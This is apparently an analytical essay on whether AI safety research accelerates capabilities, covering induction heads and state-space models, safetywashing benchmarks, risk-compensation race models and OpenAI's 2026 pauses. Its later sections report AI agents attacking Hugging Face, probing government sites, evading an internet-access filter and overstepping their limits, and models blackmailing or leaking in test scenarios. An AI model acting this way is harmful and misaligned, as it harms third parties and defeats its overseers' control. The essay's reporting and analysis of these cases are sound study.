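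Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction-heads paper, was more worried about secrecy. He wanted a large field that included academics and people with no interest in alignment, and thought barriers to sharing would slow its growth. He said that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He also thought newcomers worried far too much about such harm, because a first project was very unlikely to affect anything.

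Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, said that the company considered no area of research safe to publish as a whole. For each release, it weighed the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and it sent difficult cases to a formal review. He declined to say what the company regarded as safe because that could itself reveal something, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Even a strict review probably wouldn't have stopped the induction-heads paper, because its use to designers of state-space models was hard to foresee. Anthropic also builds frontier models, and it still has access to any findings it withholds.

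### From Mamba to the models of 2026

In December 2023, Gu and Dao's *Mamba* removed another limitation of state-space models. Earlier versions treated every token the same way, so they couldn't keep some tokens and ignore others. In Mamba, B, C and the rate at which the state changes all depend on the current token, which lets the model store a name and skip filler. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from two toy tasks, including the induction-heads task. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

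Chan then called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability had concrete side effects on capabilities. He and Nanda had earlier claimed that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he said this claim now felt substantially weaker. He still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because studying models on toy tasks was an old idea.

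Since then the doubt about scale has largely gone, at least for models with public designs. Nvidia built its Nemotron 3 family mostly from Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen team uses a related layer called Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers of its newest design. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the mixed design beat a version with full attention on eight of nine benchmarks.

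The largest example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes as a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers out of 93 layers in total. At its release, the model finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, DeepLearning.AI reported in *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable details, so outsiders can't tell whether their best models use such layers.

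### What these models owe to induction heads

Gated DeltaNet has a mixed ancestry. The title of the paper that introduced it calls it an improvement on Mamba-2, which links it to Anthropic's finding through Mamba. But the Qwen team explains the layer through a 2021 paper on "fast weights", from before Anthropic's paper on induction heads. In this picture the state is a table W that stores a value v for each key k. Plain linear attention, which dates from 2020, only ever adds to the table. Gated DeltaNet corrects it:

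W_new = αW + β(v − αWk)kᵀ

The number α controls how much old memory fades, and β controls how strongly the layer writes. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the table gives for that key. Suppose the table holds 2 for some key and the text now pairs that key with 5. Simple addition would leave 7. With α and β both equal to 1 and a key of length 1, the correction adds 3 and leaves 5. A researcher could see the use of this correction without knowing about induction heads.

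Two results suggest that H3 itself contributed less than the 2023 debate assumed. Fu and colleagues also tested models that kept two attention layers and used state-space layers for the rest. The perplexity was 19.6 with H3 layers and 19.8 with one of the older layers that had failed their tests. Today's models are also hybrids, and in a hybrid, ordinary attention can do much of the recall. H3 also did badly when the recall test got harder. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Attention gave the right answer a probability of 100% and Mamba reached 90%, but Hyena reached at most 30% and H3 less than 2%.

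The part of H3 that holds on to the previous token may have lasted. It amounts to a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. Mamba also has a short convolution, and Arora and colleagues found that Mamba can't learn this recall test without it. The Qwen design puts its queries, keys and values through short convolutions before they reach the memory. A short convolution does a job close to that of the first head in an induction pair, so the finding may well have influenced 2026 models. However, Gu and Dao call H3's version a standard local convolution, and engineers could have added one through trial and error.

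The replaceability argument about RLHF is stronger here. Several of the people behind H3 had worked on state-space models since 2020 and knew that these trailed transformers at language, so they had good reason to look for the cause. Tests of recall for neural networks had existed since 2014. They learned from Anthropic's paper which failure to look at first, and that might have saved them some months. The effect on AI as a whole must be smaller, because these layers mainly make long texts cheaper to process. That still has some value now that AI agents work through very long texts, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, sees an overall trend towards models that are cheaper to run in Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 and DeepSeek V4.

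### Using interpretability to build models

Interpretability could have a larger effect, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected, if developers used it while designing and training models. A developer who could see whether a model had learned a concept would need fewer attempts to teach it. Nanda thought that combining interpretability with RLHF could easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and that people should try it partly to learn whether it only made failures harder to spot.

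So far the public examples are mostly about architecture. Arora and colleagues overwrote parts of a model's internal state to see which component did the recall, and they recommend this method for comparing designs. *HydraHead* (2026) uses the observation that different attention heads do different jobs to decide how to mix full and linear attention. Another participant in the discussion of Mamba pointed to attention sinks. Researchers noticed that transformers put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, and that keeping them in memory lets a model keep working on very long inputs. A finding like that takes much less understanding than Bushnaq had in mind.

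Developers still make many design choices by trial and error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models that combine linear and full attention, reports that three teams independently settled on about three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. One of them, the Qwen team, chose this ratio by training models with different mixtures and comparing them. Models with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer were worse at recall.

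## Whether safety tests measure safety or capability

The Qwen team relied on tests to choose between mixtures of layers. Such a test, called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Safety researchers write benchmarks too, for example to test whether a model tells the truth or refuses to help with a crime. But if scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can train a bigger model, publish the higher score and call it progress in safety.

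In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues use the title word to mean presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risks, so this criticism came from inside the safety community. They tried to identify which safety benchmarks allow safetywashing.

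### Ranking the models twice

The researchers made a table of scores, with a row for each language model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They studied 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which had further training for conversation, and analysed the two groups separately. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were widely spread.

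Next they reduced each row to a single number. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is a list of twelve weights, one for each benchmark, then:

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out as much as possible. A benchmark that separates the models in the same way as most of the others gets a large weight. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. If the twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would capture only about 8% in a large group of models. So a model that is good at medical questions is usually good at arithmetic too.

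Finally, they ranked the models by this score, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation for n models is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Ren and colleagues write 0.8 as 80%. They reversed some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. They counted correlations below 40% as low.

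### Which tests follow capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answering well over several turns, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
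| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite a trick prompt | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not harming others to get ahead in text adventure games | −49.9% |
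| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how well answers match human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. The amount of training computation predicted MT-Bench scores about as well as the capabilities score did, with a correlation of 79.8%. A company can therefore do better on these measures of "alignment" by spending more on training.

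WMDP's negative correlation with capability is almost automatic, because it is a knowledge exam scored in reverse, and a model that knows more biology gets a lower score. The reversed scoring still makes WMDP hard to use for safetywashing, because a developer can't improve the score by making the model larger. The developer has to remove the dangerous knowledge or stop the model from giving it out.

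ETHICS tests whether a model recognises right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI measures how it acts when bad behaviour is rewarded. More capable models did better on ETHICS but worse on MACHIAVELLI. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and reported a similar gap in newer systems. In several tests, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

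The choice of scoring formula can also decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no judgement it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is always 80% sure and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. The calibration error in their Brier scores is therefore zero, but the other part of the score is 0.16 for the 80% model and 0.0475 for the 95% model. Because lower is better, the more accurate model gets the better score even though the two are equally well calibrated. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration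 error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

Instructions for using a test may not prevent its misuse. BBQ tests for bias with ambiguous questions. It also includes questions with clear answers to check ordinary comprehension, and its creators presented scores on these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Those scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

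### What a correlation leaves open

A safety property can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. People need truthful answers whether they come from a safety technique or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should work on the problems that larger models won't solve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their August 2024 summary, suggests leaving the others to capabilities researchers. That is good advice if larger models will solve those problems completely and soon enough. A correlation between rankings can't establish either, because the most capable model can also be the most truthful and still give false answers too often.

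The correlation may also have a different explanation. One reader of the summary pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and that their developers may have done more safety work on them, so safety scores could rise with capability because that work succeeded. The reader added that if developers removed weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would turn positive without any change to the test. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causes and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for deciding what to work on.

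Comparing chat models with each other also can't show the benefit of training they have all had. Human feedback can matter more than scale when only one of two models has had it, as with InstructGPT and GPT-3. But Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so scale can sometimes outweigh chat training.

The weaker correlations, for jailbreaks and bias, may be due to chance, but the strong ones, for MT-Bench and WMDP, almost certainly aren't. Even if capability and safety were unrelated, a sample of 26 models would have a correlation above 30% or below −30% about one time in seven.

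### Newer models

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The chat models included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, and they answered questions without acting as agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the exercise on later models. It uses a simpler measure of capability, the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, and starts with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

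Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but its relation to safety was much less consistent. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 models, that correlation weakened to −0.16, while the correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

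Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety between developers. In the blackmail scenarios, Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. This suggests that a developer's choices matter a good deal, though the comparison can't show which ones.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. They found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

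They found a different fault in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although they could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. A good score on R-Judge therefore doesn't necessarily reflect safety or capability.

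Other recent work suggests that greater capability can make safety worse. Li and colleagues cite several tests in which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, though they call this evidence preliminary. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) that a safety test may rightly rank GPT-5 below GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design a weapon. The positive correlations between safety and capability reported in 2024 therefore do not hold in general.

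### Credit for work that would have happened anyway

A safety test can measure capability without speeding up AI development. Suppose a company trains a larger model for commercial reasons and then advertises the model's TruthfulQA score as a safety achievement. The company gets credit it hasn't earned, but it would have trained the same model without the test.

Ren and colleagues trace this misplaced credit to three causes: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. These grants do the most direct damage because they divert money that donors meant for safety. They could also speed up AI a little if they paid for capabilities work that nobody else would have funded.

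Cotra (2023) announced in November that Open Philanthropy would pay for benchmarks of AI agents on real-world tasks. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a post on an effective altruist forum, complains that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan to test agents on software engineering. Someone who builds agents probably knows which tasks are hard for them, so his interest in building them doesn't make the grant a mistake. The test itself is the bigger concern, because other developers can use it to improve their agents.

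### Tests as targets for developers

A developer with ten ideas for training a better software agent can try each one on a small model and keep whichever scores highest on a test. This only works if the test is hard enough to separate good ideas from bad ones, so a well-made test has some value to the developer even if nobody trains a model on its questions.

In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and his co-authors distinguish "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of ability, from "hill-climbing" ones, which researchers try to score higher on. They studied only the second kind. But the distinction depends on how people use a test, which its creators can't control. GPQA's creators hoped it would help researchers learn to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, but by 2026 Wang and colleagues were using it as an ordinary measure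 of capability. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, was the lead author of both MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. He and his colleagues used both to calculate their capabilities score.

Open Philanthropy knew that its benchmarks might have this effect. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, a post about its two requests for proposals, acknowledges that benchmarks could help developers improve their designs and training methods, and that faster progress would be harmful. Its author still expected the benefits of better measurement to be larger. The team checked this judgement by surveying 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive. This shows that the funder took the danger seriously, but everyone it asked came from its own field and could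 only guess at the size of the effect.

The same disagreement comes up in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, a forum discussion. Defenders of the benchmarks say that a law restricting dangerous AI needs a threshold, and that legislators who doubt AI will matter much need evidence they can check. They also argue that AI companies already have private tests, so a public one mostly helps everyone else. A critic replies that a test designed to convince doubters may also lead them to invest in AI.

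The argument about private tests seems right for most benchmarks. One more test adds little when a company already has dozens, and somebody has to think of a method before a test can show that it works. The argument is less convincing for a test much harder than any the company has, especially if the company is willing to pay for it.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the institute where Mechanize's founders used to work. Epoch's usual backer was Open Philanthropy, but OpenAI paid for most of this project. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot and that Epoch then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions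 except those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent checks.

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the connection, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. At the announcement, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that existing models scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could get over 25%, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* recounts. Epoch revealed the funding the same day. The 25% was probably an upper limit, because OpenAI had used a version of o3 with more computing power than the one it later released.

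In January 2025, a forum post by one of Epoch's contractors, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wide attention to the arrangement. More than sixty mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to the post as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI then acknowledged that its contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. Epoch's data notes, as reproduced by Our World in Data, now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

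The secrecy was unfair to the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to work for OpenAI. It also made o3's score harder to trust, because Epoch was still preparing the 50 problems it needed for an independent check. But the secrecy isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and 300 problems are too few to teach a model much mathematics.

OpenAI could still have used the problems to compare training methods, and it did use the results to promote o3. Its rivals got less from the project, because Epoch could test their models but couldn't give them the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians directly, since it had the money and not all of Epoch's contributors were experts in AI safety. Epoch probably saved OpenAI some months of organising, but probably sped up AI progress by much less than that, because many other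 things determine how fast a model improves.

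## Whether making AI safer leads developers to go faster

Safety research could speed up AI development by making developers less afraid of the danger, even if it gives them no new techniques or tests. This would be risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective measure has made an activity safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, using some of the added safety to travel faster.

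Risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safety device's benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post introducing an interactive model of AI competition, gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples. It suggests that AI may be different, because companies will also take on more risk to beat their rivals.

### One developer

A simple illustration, with made-up numbers, shows when safer technology can lead to more danger. A developer chooses how capable to make its system, on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability c earns it c − c²/2, so each addition is worth less than the last. It also expects to lose rc, where r is the hazard per unit of capability, also between 0 and 1. Its net gain is:

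c − c²/2 − rc

At capability c, the marginal benefit of more capability is 1 − c and the marginal risk is r. The developer stops when these are equal, at c = 1 − r, so the total risk is r(1 − r).

Suppose the hazard, r, is 0.8. The developer chooses a capability of 0.2, and the risk is 0.16. Safety researchers then cut r to 0.5. The risk would fall to 0.10 if the developer changed nothing, but it now chooses a capability of 0.5, and the risk rises to 0.25. If the researchers had instead cut r to 0.1, the developer would have chosen a capability of 0.9, and the risk would have fallen to 0.09. So making a very dangerous technology modestly safer can increase the overall risk, even when a large improvement would reduce it.

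The rise from 0.16 to 0.25 isn't a bad deal for this developer, whose net gain goes up from 0.02 to 0.125. It bears all of the harm itself, so nobody else has much reason to object. An AI company wouldn't bear all the harm of a catastrophe, and this assumption matters more than any other. If the developer bears only a fraction b of the harm, it chooses c = 1 − br, and the total risk is r(1 − br):

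| Hazard r | Total risk if the developer bears all the harm | If it bears half | If it bears none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.10 |

For a developer that bears half the harm or less, every safety improvement lowers the total risk, because the developer was already going nearly as fast as it could and has little caution left to give up. Risk compensation is therefore mainly a concern with developers that hold back. The total risk is still much higher with the less cautious developers.

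It is hard to say where real AI companies belong in this table. If AI killed everyone, a company's executives would die too, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the loss. Executives who count only their own deaths have a b close to zero, while those who also care about everyone else have a b closer to 1. Even the prospect of a huge disaster may not make a company wait. If it expects a rival to go ahead, it expects to suffer the disaster whether it waits or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players in such a race may deploy as if the risk weren't there, however large it is.

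The illustration also assumes that the developer knows r. Suppose it believes, because of a misleading safety test, that the hazard is 0.1 when it is really 0.5. It will choose a capability of 0.9, and the true risk will be 0.45, instead of the 0.25 it would have accepted with accurate information. This is a reason to treat safetywashing as more serious than a dispute over credit. Finally, a real company may be unable to go faster even if alignment improves, for example because it is short of chips.

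### Several rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

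Start with the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If every team has safety s and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than seeing a rival win. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (en), or 1 if that is smaller

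With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams dislike each other half as much, they take every precaution and the danger disappears. Knowledge increases the danger in this model, and the chance of disaster rises to 67% when the two hostile teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information about rivals can either raise risk or lower it, because competitors may learn that they are far apart.

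Armstrong and his co-authors did not model safety research, but a large μ in their model means that a team gains little by skimping on precautions. A method that lets teams take precautions with less loss of speed should work much like a rise in μ. Raising μ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the chance of disaster with two hostile teams from 50% to 25%, which suggests that such a method would help even in a fierce race.

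*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models safety breakthroughs directly. In the model, a company can get more performance from its AI by accepting less safety, and a breakthrough makes its systems safer at the same performance. But the company can instead use the breakthrough to build a more powerful system, and under competition it may give up the whole safety gain to do so. Modeling Cooperation describes the result as a puzzle in which researchers make a breakthrough, every company hears about it, and a few years later AI systems are just as risky as before.

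This doesn't happen to companies at the model's "performance boundary", where any more performance would be prohibitively expensive. A reckless company may already be there, in which case a safety improvement can only make it safer. The table above shows the same pattern. With moderately careful companies, the benefit of a small improvement may be lost, and only the largest improvements are sure to help. Total risk can even rise, although Modeling Cooperation considers that very unlikely in practice because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The model also doesn't account for safety work that moves the boundary itself, for example by giving developers a new training method.

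*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between countries, adds that safety improvements are more likely to reduce total risk when the rivals are more hostile, because bitter enemies would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. Hostility itself never makes the race safer. The draft also distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard, which means taking more risk because somebody else will bear the harm. In the illustration, a company that takes more risk when r falls is showing risk compensation, and one that does so when b falls is showing moral hazard. An AI company could show both at once.

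### How much of the benefit would be left

Few of these models indicate how large the effect is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate it. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers while AI goes from automating software work on AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company wants to reach that point first, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan sets the model's parameters so that the companies put half of their computing power into capabilities, take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% figure is not a measurement but an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

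In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and the companies don't react, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. When the companies react by raising the share they devote to capabilities from 50% to 61%, the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, this acceleration cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety benefit, leaving about two-thirds or more of it.

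The companies in Gan's model also speed up when safety research becomes less productive, which risk compensation alone would not suggest. When its productivity falls by a quarter, they put 95% of their computing power into capabilities, the most the model allows. Delay is valuable in the model because researchers learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. If they learn little, the companies have less reason to wait.

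*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop building more advanced AI systems. Each advance raises their profits and adds to the danger. Roughly, a firm continues as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the chance of ruin. If another month would add 3% to its profits and carries a 2% chance of ruin, it continues. If the chance of ruin is 4%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. Reducing the hazard therefore leads firms to stop later. If firms can't see whether their rivals have stopped, they may never stop.

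The size of the effect is unknown because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan's figure of 26–34% follows from assumptions that seem reasonable, but other assumptions would give a different figure.

### The climber who is bound to fall

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give an argument against safety work that doesn't need developers to feel reassured. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her grip, so she will fall from higher up and may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. They apply this to AI as follows:

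1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, so we shouldn't do the safety work.

The philosophers consider several replies. Optimists hope safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Others would limit the damage from a disaster instead of preventing it, or argue that the benefits of AI before then make up for it. The philosophers answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people, that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and that even a balance between safety and danger will fluctuate until danger briefly exceeds safety. They also suggest that AI which looks safe will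 attract more funding, so disaster may come earlier.

The argument depends mostly on treating its first step as certain. If the chalk gave the climber even a one-in-three chance of reaching the top, that chance would have to be weighed against the worse fall. A climber can also come down, just as a company can stop building more powerful systems. The argument is better as advice about which safety work to do. A patch that hides the small failures of weak models but does nothing about the large failures of strong ones is very much like the chalk. Small failures are also useful because they frighten people while there is still time to act.

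### When only careful companies adopt the safeguards

Some safety advocates have nearly the opposite worry, that safety research slows down the wrong companies. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI also improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their models in their own research.
2. Companies with stricter safety standards develop AI more slowly.
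3. Reckless companies are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Unless rules bind everyone, careful companies will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

Each new safeguard then puts the careful companies further behind, and the first premise makes the gap grow. For example, two companies might start the year level, each releasing four models a year. Researchers correctly find that every model needs another month of testing, but only one company does the extra tests. If it can do nothing else during them, it ends the year four months behind the company that ignored the research.

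The third premise is close to a definition. The second is a standard assumption in models of AI races. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, assumes that safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones. This is true of long tests and of refusing lucrative contracts, but it was not true of RLHF, which made models easier to sell. The fourth premise fails in the same cases, because reckless companies will also adopt safeguards that customers want. The argument therefore applies to safeguards that take time or money and don't improve the product, which may well include the ones that matter most for preventing catastrophe.

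The first premise has not fitted the record very well so far. Anthropic started five years after OpenAI and caught up, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026. Leads may start to compound once AI does most of the research, but until then a company that falls a few months behind can catch up.

Rivals may also respond to restraint by slowing down. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies cuts its capabilities research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three accepted the same limit. But if the prize for winning is small compared with what a company has anyway, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

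The usual remedy is binding rules. If the law requires every company to do the extra month of testing, the careful company doesn't fall behind by doing it. The heads of two leading companies have said something similar. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

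Helping careful companies instead is less reliable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably make AI safer unless those developers are considerably more careful than their competitors. Voluntary promises are even weaker. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, since it doesn't limit the speed of development or penalize companies that break it.

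Risk compensation also depends on the form of a rule. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow stops a company from turning a safety gain into speed. If a rule instead allows a release as soon as a model passes its tests, better alignment methods let the company release sooner by helping the model pass.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI spent much of the summer of 2026 holding back its models. On 20 July, it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to its technical report on the incident. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and that it had paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet new controls.

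Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests.

The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, according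 to Reuters, that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

This case only partly fits the argument about careful and reckless companies. OpenAI stopped because its agents had broken into other people's computers, so its restraint is not good evidence that it was already the careful one. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer. But competition continued while OpenAI was holding back its next model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. There is no evidence that either rival moved faster because of OpenAI's trouble.

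The Hugging Face attack also gives some support to the story of the climber. It killed nobody, and it led OpenAI to tighten its controls and stop for a while. If better alignment methods had prevented the attack, OpenAI would have had less reason to stop in August, and the first alarming failure might have come from a stronger model. But the lesson didn't prevent the incident of 20 September.

### Whether an earlier release counts as acceleration

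GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of the effect that critics have in mind. OpenAI held the model back after it failed its alignment tests. Other things being equal, a method that kept the model within its limits would have allowed OpenAI to release it in October, and the research behind that method would have accelerated AI in the ordinary sense of the word.

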